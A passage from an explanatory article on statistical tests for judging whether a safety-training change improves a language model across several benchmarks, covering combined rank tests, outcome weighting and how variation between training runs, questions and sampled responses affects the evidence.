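| 3 | +6 | +1 | +4 | 11 |
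| 4 | +2 | +5 | +3 | 10 |
| 5 | −1 | +4 | +6 | 9 |
| 6 | +3 | −2 | +5 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 17 | 17 | 53 |

Rosenbaum counts only the positive ranks, which gives 20 + 19 + 19 = 58 instead of 53. The two versions always give the same p-value. The ranks add up to 63, so the signed total is twice the positive total minus 63, and any reversal of signs that raises one total also raises the other.

Ranking each benchmark separately gives the benchmarks roughly equal influence, whatever their units or spread. If every difference on C had been ten times as large, the ranks, and therefore T, would stay the same. A sign-flip test on the raw sums would change, because C would dominate them. Pair 2 would have a sum of 4 + 6 − 20 = −10, and the p-value would double from 1/64 to 2/64. A developer can also choose unequal influence by multiplying each benchmark's signed ranks by its own weight before adding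 them. In *Multivariate One-Sided Testing in Matched Observational Studies as an Adversarial Game*, Cohen, Olson and Fogarty (2019) treat Rosenbaum's 1997 test as the special case in which every weight is one.

### Reversing whole pairs

As with a single benchmark, the p-value comes from counting sign patterns, but here the opposite coin toss would have swapped the two models in a pair on every benchmark at once. In pair 1, the differences of +5, +3 and +1 would have become −5, −3 and −1, and the pair score would have changed from 9 to −9.

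Six tosses give 64 ways of putting plus or minus signs in front of 9, 8, 11, 10, 9 and 6. The observed scores are all positive, so their total of 53 is the largest possible. The next largest is 41, which comes from reversing pair 6. Only one of the 64 patterns gives a total of at least 53, so p = 1/64 = 0.016.

This is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. The developer can reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, even though no single benchmark was significant after the Bonferroni correction. Each benchmark had one loss, but each loss fell in a different pair, where the gains on the other two benchmarks outweighed it.

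The result would have been weaker if the three losses, −1, −2 and −2, had all fallen in one pair. Rearranging the differences within each column to make this happen would leave the separate p-values for A, B and C unchanged, along with the total of 53. But that pair would score −5, and reversing it would raise the total to 63. At least two patterns would then reach 53, so p could not be below 2/64 = 0.031. Unlike the three separate tests, the combined test depends on how the benchmarks move together from pair to pair.

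A developer who reversed the 18 differences separately would lose this information. Of the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible patterns, 89 give a total of at least 53, so the p-value would appear to be 0.0003. That calculation assumes 18 independent coin tosses when there were only six. In the extreme case where the developer listed benchmark A three times under different names, reversing whole pairs would give p = 2/64, the same as for A alone, because the copies always change sign together. Reversing the differences separately would give 0.00009, even though the copies add no evidence.

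Because each pair's results stay together, the developer also doesn't have to estimate the correlations between benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues point out that this kind of inference treats the scores each unit would get with and without the treatment as fixed and only the assignment as random, so it needs no model of how the scores arise. The 64 totals spread out more if two benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, because their signed ranks reinforce each other within pairs, and bunch together if the benchmarks tend to move in opposite directions, because the signed ranks partly cancel. Either way, the developer compares the observed total with totals that already reflect the correlation.

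The drawback of this convenience is that the developer has to count the patterns afresh for each experiment, because the totals depend on the pair scores. For a single benchmark with six untied differences, the 64 totals always come from the ranks 1 to 6, so one printed table serves every experiment. Software often uses a normal approximation instead of counting. According to R Documentation, the p-value is based on this approximation when the user fixes the weights in advance, which is reasonable for large experiments. In the six-pair example, the squares of the pair scores add up to 483, so the 64 totals have a standard deviation of about 22, and 53 is 2.4 standard deviations above zero. The normal approximation then gives p = 0.008, which is half the exact value and lower than any exact sign-flip test with six pairs could produce.

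Adding benchmarks cannot lower the minimum p-value of 1/64 either, though it can make it more likely that every pair score is positive. Only adding pairs can lower the minimum.

In larger data sets, the combined test can give a smaller p-value than any of the separate tests. Rosenbaum applied it to 86 pairs of Israeli schools. If chance alone had determined which school in each pair had the smaller classes, the one-sided p-values would be 0.0012 for mathematics, 0.00037 for the verbal test and 0.00018 for the two combined. Because nobody had assigned the class sizes at random, Rosenbaum was mainly interested in how much hidden bias it would take to explain the results.

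### Counting only the pairs that improved on everything

The coherent signed rank statistic lets a gain on one benchmark compensate for a loss on another within the same pair. Pair 2 scores +8 even though the changed model answered fewer harmless requests than its baseline. Someone who considers a model better only if it improves in every respect may want a stricter comparison.

Numbers have a complete order because, of any two different numbers, one is larger. If a model must beat another on every benchmark to count as better, sets of scores have only a partial order. A model that wins on benchmark A but loses on benchmark C is neither better nor worse than its rival. Rosenbaum (1991), in *Some Poset Statistics*, introduced a family of statistics for such data ("poset" is short for partially ordered set). One of them extends Wilcoxon's rank sum, the counterpart of the signed rank statistic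 for unpaired groups. Mondal and Hinrichs (2016), in *Rank Tests from Partially Ordered Data Using Importance and MCMC Sampling Methods*, later reanalysed the data from Rosenbaum's paper, on lead absorption in the children of workers at a battery factory.

Rosenbaum followed this in 1994 with a version for treatments that should affect several outcomes in known directions. Each unit's score is the number of other units it beats on every outcome, minus the number that beat it on every outcome. RDocumentation includes code for this version. The idea is still in use, and *Analysis of Partially Ordered Data* (Mao, 2024) provides software for comparing two groups under a "consensus order".

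When the comparison is only within pairs, a pair scores +1 if the changed model did better on every benchmark, −1 if it did worse on every benchmark, and 0 otherwise. In the six-pair example, pairs 1, 3 and 4 score +1, and pairs 2, 5 and 6 score 0 because each includes one loss, so the total is 3. Reversing a pair that scores 0 doesn't change the total, so only three coin tosses matter. Of their eight possible outcomes, only the observed one gives a total as high as 3, so p = 1/8 = 0.125 and the developer can't reject the null hypothesis.

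The stricter rule scores any trade-off as 0, however large the gains. If a change raised A and B but lowered C in every pair, the p-value would therefore be 1. The coherent signed rank statistic can still lead to a rejection, because in every pair the ranks gained on A and B may add up to more than the rank lost on C.

The rule loses considerable power, though, because it discards half the pairs in the example and ignores the sizes of the gains in the rest. A pair with differences of +6, +6 and −1 counts the same as a pair with −6, −6 and +1. The p-value can fall below 0.05 only if at least five pairs are ordered, and with exactly five, all must favour the change.

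Every extra benchmark makes it harder to get enough ordered pairs, because it can make an ordered pair unordered but never the reverse. Suppose that each benchmark improves in five pairs out of six, as in the example, and that the benchmarks are independent. All three would improve together in 58% of pairs, so the developer would need about nine pairs to expect five in which all three improve. With ten benchmarks, all would improve together in only 16% of pairs, and the developer would need about 31 pairs.

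Counting only the pairs in which every benchmark moves in the same direction doesn't support a stronger conclusion, either. Suppose the change raises A and B in every pair but has no effect on C. C will still go up by chance in about half the pairs. Those pairs score +1, the others score 0, and none scores −1. With twenty pairs, about ten would score +1, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The test would reject the null hypothesis even though the change did nothing for C.

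### What a rejection establishes

The coherent signed rank test has a similar limit. Its p-value of 0.016 in the six-pair example is not evidence that C improved. If C had not changed at all, the pair scores from A and B alone would have been 8, 10, 7, 7, 3 and 1. All six are positive, so the p-value would still have been 1/64, or 0.016.

The meaning of a rejection depends on the null hypothesis. The calculation with the 64 patterns assumes that the change has no effect on any score in any run. Cohen and colleagues show that tests of this kind are also valid for a wider null hypothesis, under which the treatment may do harm but not good. For the six pairs, this means that no run would score higher on any benchmark with the change than without it. Harm makes a high total less likely, so allowing for it does not raise the risk of a false alarm above the chosen level.

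This hypothesis is narrower than the global null for average effects, δₖ ≤ 0 for every k. Cohen and colleagues distinguish the two, and the difference affects what the developer may claim. Consider a change that raises A by 4 points in one run out of ten, lowers it by 1 point in the other nine, and leaves B and C alone. It lowers A by half a point on average, so no benchmark improves on average. But A does improve in some runs, so rejecting the narrower hypothesis would be correct. If the change has the same effect in every run, an improvement in one run means an improvement on average, but six pairs can't establish that the effect is constant.

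With p = 0.016, the developer can claim, at the 0.05 level, that the change would raise the score of at least one of the twelve runs on at least one of the three benchmarks. The test does not identify the run or the benchmark, or show that all three benchmarks improved.

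## Other one-directional tests and the choice of weights

The coherent signed rank statistic gives every benchmark the same weight. Clinical trial statisticians have devised many other ways to combine several outcomes in one test. These tests differ mainly in how much weight each outcome gets, and in whether the analyst fixes the weights beforehand or computes them from the data.

### Hotelling's T-squared

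The standard test for several means at once is Hotelling's T-squared. With n pairs it is

T² = n · d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄

where d̄ lists the mean paired differences and S is the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how much they vary on each benchmark and how far they vary together. T² measures how far the means are from zero, relative to the noise. In the six-pair example it gives a p-value of 0.008, if the differences follow a normal distribution.

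But T² doesn't depend on whether the differences are improvements or harms. If every difference on C were reversed, so that the changed model answered 2.8 points fewer harmless requests on average, T² and its p-value would be the same. The same is true if all eighteen differences were reversed, so that the change had made everything worse. Lachin (2014), in *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes*, considers such a test inappropriate for showing a benefit because it also detects harm. Testing in every direction also reduces power. For two equally affected outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, Lachin's one-directional test needs 32% fewer participants than T² to reach 90% power.

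Tamhane and Logan (2003), in *Multiple Endpoints*, describe a simple modification by the statistician Dean Follmann, which rejects if T² is significant at twice the chosen level and the mean differences add up to more than zero. The modified test can't reject when every outcome got worse, but it can when only some did. With C reversed, the three mean differences still add up to +3.2, so it would still reject.

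### O'Brien's rank-sum test

O'Brien (1984), in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints*, compared five tests, including a new one based on ranks. It is meant for two unpaired groups, such as six changed models and eight baselines trained with unrelated seeds. The analyst pools the groups and ranks everyone on each outcome, with the highest rank for the best result. Each subject's ranks are then added up:

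Sᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢₖ

where Rᵢₖ is the rank of subject i on outcome k. An ordinary t test compares the average sum in the two groups. The coherent signed rank statistic applies much the same idea to matched pairs. In O'Brien's simulations, the rank-sum test had relatively good power and an accurate false-alarm rate, and O'Brien recommended it for general use. It has most power when one treatment is better on every outcome.

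The t test on the rank sums assumes that the two groups would have the same distribution if the treatment had no effect. But a treatment can change the spread of the results without making them better or worse overall. For example, a safety training change might make refusals vary more from run to run. If the more variable group is also the smaller one, the t test underestimates the noise and gives too many false positives.

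Huang, Tilley and colleagues (2005), in *Adjusting O'Brien's Test to Control Type I Error*, worked out when this happens and how to correct it. They keep the rank sums but replace O'Brien's variance with one that remains valid in large samples when the distributions differ. According to *A rank-based test for comparison of multidimensional outcomes*, the corrected tests gain power when all the differences point the same way, but may lose it when some are positive and others negative. The six-pair example doesn't need the correction because its null hypothesis is that the change affects no score in any run, so under that hypothesis the change can't alter the spread either.

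### Least squares and negative weights

O'Brien's other two tests combine the t statistics for the separate outcomes. They assume normally distributed data and an effect that is the same on every outcome when measured in standard deviations. The ordinary least squares (OLS) version gives the outcomes equal weight:

t_OLS = Σₖ tₖ / √(Σₖ Σₗ rₖₗ)

Here tₖ is the t statistic for outcome k and rₖₗ is the correlation between outcomes k and l. The denominator is larger when the outcomes are positively correlated, because their errors then add up instead of cancelling.

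The power of this test depends on the total effect, not on how it is spread over the outcomes. Logan and Tamhane, in *On O'Brien's OLS and GLS Tests for Multiple Endpoints*, simulated four outcomes with correlations of 0.5. Power was 15% when the treatment shifted one outcome by 0.4 standard deviations and 81% when it shifted all four by that much. Shifts of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0 have the same total as shifts of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and power was 60% for both. So a large gain on one benchmark can make up for a loss on another.

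The generalised least squares (GLS) version uses the correlations to estimate the shared effect more precisely. Its weights are w = R⁻¹1, where R is the correlation matrix and 1 is a column of ones, and the statistic is

t_GLS = Σₖ wₖtₖ / √(Σₖ wₖ)

An outcome that is highly correlated with the others gets less weight because it adds little new information, and its weight can even be negative. Suppose one benchmark has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others, and those two have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The GLS weights are then in the ratio −2 : 3 : 3. If the t statistics are 4, 1 and 1, the weighted sum is −8 + 3 + 3 = −2, so the combined result is evidence against the change even though all three benchmarks improved.

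The calculation makes sense if the assumption of equal effects is true. An unusually high score on the first benchmark then suggests lucky noise that the other two partly share, and the negative weight subtracts that noise. But if the change helps the first benchmark more than the others, the test treats the extra gain as noise. Logan and Tamhane prefer the OLS version, which can't produce negative weights, had similar power in simulations, and approaches its theoretical distribution faster as the sample grows.

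### The Wei-Lachin test

L. J. Wei and John Lachin proposed a test that also adds the outcomes with equal weights but doesn't assume equal effects. In its simplest form it is

Z = Σₖ d̄ₖ / √(Σₖ Σₗ vₖₗ)

where vₖₗ is the estimated covariance between the mean differences on outcomes k and l. In large samples, Z follows the standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis. The outcomes need not be of the same type. Lachin applies the test to means, proportions and times until an event, and to mixtures of these.

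This simple form suits outcomes on a common scale. If one benchmark is scored as a percentage and another by a judge's rating from 1 to 10, the percentage will dominate the sum. Lachin's alternatives for such cases are to divide each difference by its standard deviation before adding, or to add the separate Z statistics. *Assessing allocation bias in stratified clinical trials with multi-component endpoints* extends the test to trials divided into strata. A developer who trained pairs of models in two sizes could use this version, with each size as a stratum.

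The best weights depend on the pattern of true effects, which nobody knows in advance. In favour of equal weights, Lachin cites a proof by H. Frick that, among weighted sums, the equally weighted one minimises the greatest possible loss of efficiency relative to the best weights. The proof requires a condition that always holds when the outcomes are positively correlated. Benchmarks that reward refusal often correlate negatively with those that penalise over-refusal, so a developer should check the condition. If it fails, Frick's method gives other weights.

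The Wei-Lachin test can find an effect that a cruder summary misses. Lachin reanalysed a diabetes prevention trial, comparing 571 people on a diet and exercise programme with 557 on the drug metformin. Doctors diagnose metabolic syndrome when a patient meets at least three of five criteria, such as a large waist or high blood pressure. After three years, 18.2% of the diet and exercise group and 20.1% of the metformin group had the syndrome (one-sided p = 0.22). The Wei-Lachin test on the six underlying measurements gave p = 0.0002. This does not mean the diet and exercise group did better on every measurement, since its fasting glucose was very slightly worse. Much of the gain came from using the measurements themselves, since the same test on the five yes-or-no criteria gave p = 0.009.

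Lachin also calculates that two separate tests with a Bonferroni correction need 64% more participants than the combined test, for two equally affected outcomes with a correlation of 0.5. This comparison favours the combined test because equal effects are the best case for a sum, and because the calculation requires each separate test to reach 90% power by itself. A developer satisfied with a significant result on either outcome would need fewer participants than the calculation gives for separate tests.

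### Pairwise scoring

Another family of tests compares subjects two at a time and asks only which one did better overall. Dianne Finkelstein and David Schoenfeld introduced an influential version in 1999 for trials in which some patients die. As *The Finkelstein–Schoenfeld Test* explains, the analyst compares every patient with every other, first on the most important outcome, usually survival. If that doesn't settle which patient did better, the comparison moves to the next outcome on the list. The score uᵢⱼ is +1 if patient i did better, −1 if patient j did, and 0 if no outcome settles it. Each patient's total is

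Uᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ

and the test asks whether the totals are higher in the treated group.

*Global rank tests for multiple, possibly censored, outcomes* (Ramchandani et al., 2016) places several such tests in one general class. The approach makes few assumptions about how the data are distributed and allows flexible weighting of the outcomes. It also handles censored outcomes, such as the survival time of a patient who was still alive when the trial ended.

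A ranked list of outcomes is an extreme form of weighting, because the second outcome counts only when the first is tied. Suppose the developer compares the two models in each of the six pairs and ranks A first. There are no ties on A, so B and C don't affect the result. The changed model wins five pairs and loses one, so p = 7/64 = 0.11, the same as in a sign test on A alone.

If the developer had decided beforehand to treat differences of less than 2 points as ties, pair 5, which has a difference of −1 on A, would be decided on B. The changed model gained 4 points on B, so it would win all six pairs and p would fall to 1/64. The threshold for a tie can therefore change the result, and the developer has to set it before seeing the scores. This kind of test has the most power when the change affects the first outcome on the list.

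### From fixed weights to free weights

Many of the tests that add outcomes together belong on a single scale, according to how freely the analyst may choose the weights. Cohen and colleagues make this precise. Let Tₖ be the signed rank total for benchmark k and Vₖₗ the covariance of the totals for k and l over the possible coin tosses. The test statistic is the largest value of

Σₖ wₖTₖ / √(Σₖ Σₗ wₖwₗVₖₗ)

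over all the weights that the analyst allows. The denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, so the statistic counts how many standard deviations the sum is above zero.

If the analyst allows only equal weights, the test is the coherent signed rank test, whose standardised sum in the six-pair example is 2.41. If each benchmark must get either all the weight or none, the test uses the best single benchmark. The analyst can also allow any non-negative weights, or any weights at all, including negative ones.

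The table compares these four choices. The approximate p-values assume the totals follow a normal distribution, and the one for the best single benchmark includes a Bonferroni correction. The exact p-values come from counting the 64 possible coin-toss patterns, with the weights chosen again for each pattern if the test allows it.

| Weights allowed | Largest standardised sum | Cut-off at the 0.05 level | Approximate p | Exact p |
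|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, fixed beforehand | 2.41 | 1.64 | 0.008 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
| All on the best single benchmark | 1.99 | 2.13 | 0.070 | 6/64 = 0.094 |
| Best non-negative weights | 2.41 | 2.18 | 0.029 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
| Any weights at all | 2.41 | 2.80 | 0.12 | 2/64 = 0.031 |

The test based on the best single benchmark uses the largest of the three observed totals, which is 19, on A. Two of the 64 patterns give a total of at least 19 on A, two others do so on B, and two more on C, so the largest total is at least 19 in six patterns and the p-value is 6/64. This equals the Bonferroni-corrected p-value because no pattern reaches 19 on two benchmarks. If the benchmarks were more closely related, the patterns would overlap, and this test would give a smaller p-value than Bonferroni. For instance, if B and C were copies of A, the p-value would be 2/64.

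The more freedom the analyst has to choose the weights, the higher the cut-off must be. Even if the change does nothing, some benchmarks will go up by chance, and an analyst who chooses the weights after seeing the results will give those benchmarks more weight. The largest standardised sum therefore tends to be higher under the null hypothesis than a sum with fixed weights.

In the example, the extra freedom to choose weights barely helps. The best weights, about 34% on A, 30% on B and 35% on C, raise the standardised sum from only 2.412 to 2.413, but the developer would have to meet a higher cut-off.

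### The best non-negative weights

The test with the best non-negative weights takes its name from the chi-bar-squared distribution, which describes the square of its statistic in large samples. A chi-squared variable with i degrees of freedom, χ²ᵢ, is the sum of the squares of i independent standard normal variables. The chi-bar-squared distribution is a mixture of these:

P(χ̄² ≥ c) = Σᵢ pᵢ · P(χ²ᵢ ≥ c)

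Here pᵢ is the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the best combination gives positive weight to exactly i benchmarks. When i = 0, the statistic is zero. With the covariances in the six-pair example, the probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 benchmarks are about 0.22, 0.44, 0.28 and 0.06. These probabilities give the cut-off of 2.18, below the 2.80 for unrestricted weights.

Because the probabilities depend on the correlations, some analysts use a bound that holds for any correlations. This bound can set the cut-off higher than necessary. In a study of four chemicals in smokers' urine, Cohen and colleagues calculated a cut-off of 2.20 from the plausible range of correlations. The general bound gave 2.96, only slightly below the 3.08 for unrestricted weights.

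An older family of tests also uses the chi-bar-squared distribution but restricts the estimated effects, rather than the weights, to be non-negative. This restriction can produce absurd results. Tamhane and Logan warn that if the outcomes are highly correlated, these likelihood ratio tests can conclude that a treatment helps even when every observed difference is negative.

Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 and standardised results of −1 and −3. Given the fall of 3 on the second, we would expect a fall of 2.7 on the first. The first fell by only 1, so the test estimates that the change raised it by 1.7. The test statistic is 15.2, far above the cut-off of about 5, so the test finds an improvement even though both scores fell. In effect, it gives the second benchmark a negative weight. The test of Cohen and colleagues can't find an improvement when both scores fall, because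 it uses non-negative weights and the weighted sum is then never positive.

### Unrestricted weights

Rosenbaum (2016), in *Using Scheffé projections for multiple outcomes in an observational study*, lets the analyst choose any weights. The method adapts Henry Scheffé's 1953 correction, which covers every possible weighted combination at once, so an analyst can search the data for the most striking combination and still control the risk of a false alarm. In Rosenbaum's study of smoking and gum disease, the finding least sensitive to hidden bias combined the upper and lower teeth with more weight on the lower, a pattern that would have been hard to predict.

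Rosenbaum's software manual, *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Multiple Outcomes*, gives both calculations. If the developer fixed the weights before seeing the results, the p-value for a standardised sum of 2.41 is the area under the normal curve above 2.41, or 0.008. If the developer chose them afterwards, the p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2.41² = 5.81, or 0.12. The second p-value is larger because it allows for all the other weights the developer might have chosen.

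Unrestricted weights also prevent the test from showing improvement, because a negative weight counts a loss as evidence in favour of the change. If every sign on C were reversed, the best weights would be positive on A and B and negative on C, and the largest standardised sum would again be 2.41. If all eighteen signs were reversed, all three weights would be negative and the largest sum would still be 2.41. Rejection therefore shows only that the change had some effect. The same is true of Hotelling's T-squared, a closely related test whose statistic is the largest squared t statistic that any weighted combination of the outcomes can produce.

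The manual also describes a compromise in which the analyst names one combination in advance but may also examine all the others. With two outcomes, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the planned combination has a standardised value of at least 1.895, or if any other has a squared standardised value of at least 7.077, equivalent to an absolute value of 2.66. If the analyst tested the planned combination alone, the threshold would be 1.645. A developer could use the planned combination to test for improvement and the others to look for unexpected effects, but a combination with a negative weight would still not be evidence of improvement.

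### Which weights give the most power

Fixed equal weights do best when the gains are spread evenly. If three benchmarks are uncorrelated and each standardised total averages 1.5, the equally weighted sum has 83% power at the 0.05 level, while a test of the best single benchmark has 61%. If one benchmark's total averages 2.6 and the other two benchmarks don't change, the equally weighted sum has only 44% power, because it adds the noise of the two unaffected benchmarks. The test of the best single benchmark then has 69%.

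Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 300 pairs and three outcomes, which also allowed for hidden bias. Equal weights performed best when the effects were equal. The best non-negative weights performed best when one effect was strong, one moderate and one weak, and they were never the worst of the three methods in the cases tried. Cohen and colleagues compare the higher cut-off to a premium for insurance against a bad choice of weights.

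A developer who expects a similar gain on every benchmark should therefore fix equal weights. One who can't predict which benchmarks will show gains has reason to accept the loss of power from a test that doesn't fix the weights in advance, or to choose the weights using some of the pairs and run the test on the others.

### How rough the approximations are

Six pairs are too few for any of the normal approximations in the table. A standardised sum of this kind cannot exceed the square root of the number of pairs. With six pairs that limit is √6 = 2.45, so the sum cannot reach the cut-off of 2.80 for unrestricted weights, which requires at least eight pairs. The smallest p-value that Scheffé's correction can give with six pairs and three benchmarks is 0.11, so the 0.12 in the example is almost as small as possible.

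Counting the patterns avoids this problem. When any weights are allowed, only two of the 64 patterns, the observed one and its mirror image, give a largest standardised sum of at least 2.41, so the exact p-value is 2/64 = 0.031. For fixed equal weights, the approximation errs in the other direction.

The tests that estimate the noise from the data can be much further off. The sum of the three mean differences is 8.83, and its estimated standard error is only 0.70 because the six pair scores happen to be very similar. The t statistic is therefore 12.6, which with five degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.00003. This p-value is more than 500 times smaller than the exact p-value of 1/64, and it is correct only if the pair scores follow a normal distribution.

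Even when the data are normal, there may be too few observations to estimate the correlations. In Tamhane and Logan's simulations with six outcomes and only ten degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, an approximate likelihood ratio test gave false alarms 36% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Their corrected version gave them just under 5% of the time.

### Who should set the weights

If the developer wants to claim that a weighted average rose, the weights are part of the claim. If the developer only wants to reject the hypothesis that the change helps no run on any benchmark, any non-negative weights fixed in advance give a valid test, and the choice affects only its power. The weights most likely to detect an effect may not reflect which benchmarks matter, because a benchmark with little noise is useful for detection even if few people care about its result.

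Weights that express what matters should come from the people who bear the consequences, or at least from someone who can speak for them. In medicine, *Benefit-risk balance of S-1 versus UFT as adjuvant chemotherapy*, a reanalysis of a rectal cancer trial, points out that pairwise comparisons let patients, doctors, researchers and regulators each set their own order of priority. *Cultivating Patient Preferences in ALS Clinical Trials* scores people with the nerve disease ALS according to the abilities patients most want to keep. For a safety training change, someone who relies on a model for medical questions may put far more weight on C than someone worried about weapons.

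The developer can report how much such disagreements affect the result. In the six-pair example, tripling the weight of any one benchmark leaves all six pair scores positive, so the exact p-value stays at 1/64 for anyone who chooses weights within that range. If different weights led to different results, choosing the most favourable weights after seeing the results would be another form of searching, and the developer would have to adjust the cut-off to allow for it.

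Equal weights are also a choice, because they weight each concern by the number of benchmarks that measure it. A and B both concern harmful requests, so harmful requests get two-thirds of the total weight and harmless requests get one-third. If the developer adds two more jailbreak benchmarks, the share for harmless requests falls to one-fifth, although nobody has decided that over-refusal matters less. The developer could instead divide the weight equally between the two concerns, then equally among the benchmarks within each. With the original three benchmarks, this would give A and B a quarter each and C a half.

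Generalised least squares uses the correlations in the data to set the weights. If two benchmarks are almost identical and equally correlated with a third, they automatically share the weight that one of them would have had alone. But correlations in the data need not reflect what the benchmarks are about. In the six-pair example, the paired differences on A and B have a correlation of −0.24, even though both benchmarks concern harmful requests. A method that relied on this correlation would not treat them as measuring related things. The correlation is also a very imprecise estimate, because it comes from only six pairs.

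## How many independent pieces of evidence there are

Suppose an experiment has six pairs of training runs and three benchmarks with 400 questions each. If the developer collected five responses to each question from each model, the twelve models would produce 72,000 graded responses, but the sign-flip test would still have only six independent observations, one from each pair. A developer who instead treated the responses, questions or benchmarks as independent would get a much smaller p-value, but for a different claim.

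An evaluation can repeat four things, and each kind of repetition reduces a different uncertainty.

| More of these | Give a better estimate of |
|---|---|
| Sampled responses | how this model answers these questions |
| Questions | how this model answers questions of this kind |
| Benchmarks | how this model behaves in different kinds of test |
| Training runs | what the training method does to models |

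### Responses and questions

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts and collected 20 responses to each prompt, using four temperatures and five random seeds. The seeds affect only the choice of words, so the model stays the same. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where a model should almost always repeat itself, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

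This instability matters a great deal when measuring how a model treats one particular request, but less for an overall score, because most of it averages out across prompts. If the model had a 50% chance of refusing each of a quarter of the 876 prompts and never varied on the rest, a refusal rate based on one response per prompt would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

The choice of questions is a separate source of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. With n questions and s responses to each, the variance of the mean score is

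(V_q + V_r/s)/n

where V_q is the variance between questions in the model's expected score, and V_r is the average variance between responses to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, V_q is 1/12 and V_r is 1/6. Collecting unlimited responses would then remove two-thirds of the variance, and only more questions could reduce the rest.

Whether the choice of questions should count as uncertainty depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have included. For benchmark accuracy, V_q drops out of the formula, because a repeat of the test would use the same questions. Uncertainty is larger for generalised accuracy,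 so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider pool of questions (NIST, *New Report*).

Questions often come in groups, too. The reading test DROP asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for the groups, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Jailbreak benchmarks may have a similar problem, since they often wrap one harmful request in several different templates. According to work by Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual normal approximation understates the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

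The sign-flip test can handle groups if all the questions in a group change sign together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents configure software, does this with 14 families of related tasks. In a comparison of two Gemini models, 24 of the 16,384 possible sign patterns gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.0015. This is good evidence that one finished model outperforms the other on such tasks, but not evidence about how either model's training method would perform in a new run.

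### One model or a training method

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished results about one trained copy of a model, which they call an artifact, from claims about the training procedure, which need several copies trained from different random starting points (seeds). They worked with BERT, an earlier language model that most researchers had studied through a few released copies. They released 25 copies trained from different seeds, along with a method for estimating uncertainty that resamples seeds as well as test questions.

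The variance shows why extra questions can't replace extra runs. Suppose that runs of the same training method differ in their true benchmark scores with variance τ², and that random responses add variance σ² per question. With R runs and n questions, the variance of the average benchmark score is

τ²/R + σ²/(Rn)

Adding questions to the benchmark shrinks only the second term. With a single run, the first term stays at τ², and the developer can't estimate τ² because there is no second run to compare with the first.

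Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Models first learn from a large body of text (pretraining) and then go through post-training, which includes safety training. For each of 25 pretraining data sets, the researchers took three base models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave each base model the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The resulting 150 one-billion-parameter models each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

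A single model's non-refusal rate estimated the average for its data set with a standard error of 3.44 points. Random variation in responses explains almost none of this, since it contributes at most 0.2 points with about 64,000 responses per model. Using three base models reduced the standard error to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by √3. When Chang and colleagues compared two data sets using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons ranked the data sets in the opposite order to the averages over all six models. If a developer compared one changed model with one unrelated baseline and the runs varied this much, the difference would have a standard error of 3.44 × √2, or 4.9 points. A gain of 3 points, like those in the six-pair example, could then easily arise by chance.

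The pretraining run also affects which jailbreaks succeed. For two models built on the same base model, the non-refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and 0.779 when the data differed as well. Out of 91 attack templates, the most successful one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the pretraining data. A developer who trains against the most successful attack on one model may therefore be fixing a weakness specific to that run.

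These results also affect how to choose the pairs. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the models from the three runs had correlations averaging 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds. Sharing a pretraining seed made the models only slightly more alike, so pairing by that seed may remove little noise. Sharing a base model made them much more alike, but if all six pairs started from one base model, the conclusion would apply only to that model. Giving each pair its own base model would keep the benefit of matching and extend the conclusion to new pretraining runs.

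### Small effects and unlucky seeds

Variation between runs matters most when the effect is small. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on two harmless data sets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The widest gap among many was between one seed at 73% and another at 82%. Some of that gap reflects the random choice of words, because the researchers sampled the responses at a nonzero temperature. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, and a single run would have been enough to detect this. But a single run could easily have given the wrong answer about smaller effects, such as that of temperature on the Llama models.

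An unlucky seed can also lower several scores at once. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and its average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the second run, the logic score was 35.6, compared with about 55 in the other two, and 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3%. Someone who saw only that run might have taken the drops in accuracy, logic and formatting as three separate signs that the training recipe was bad.

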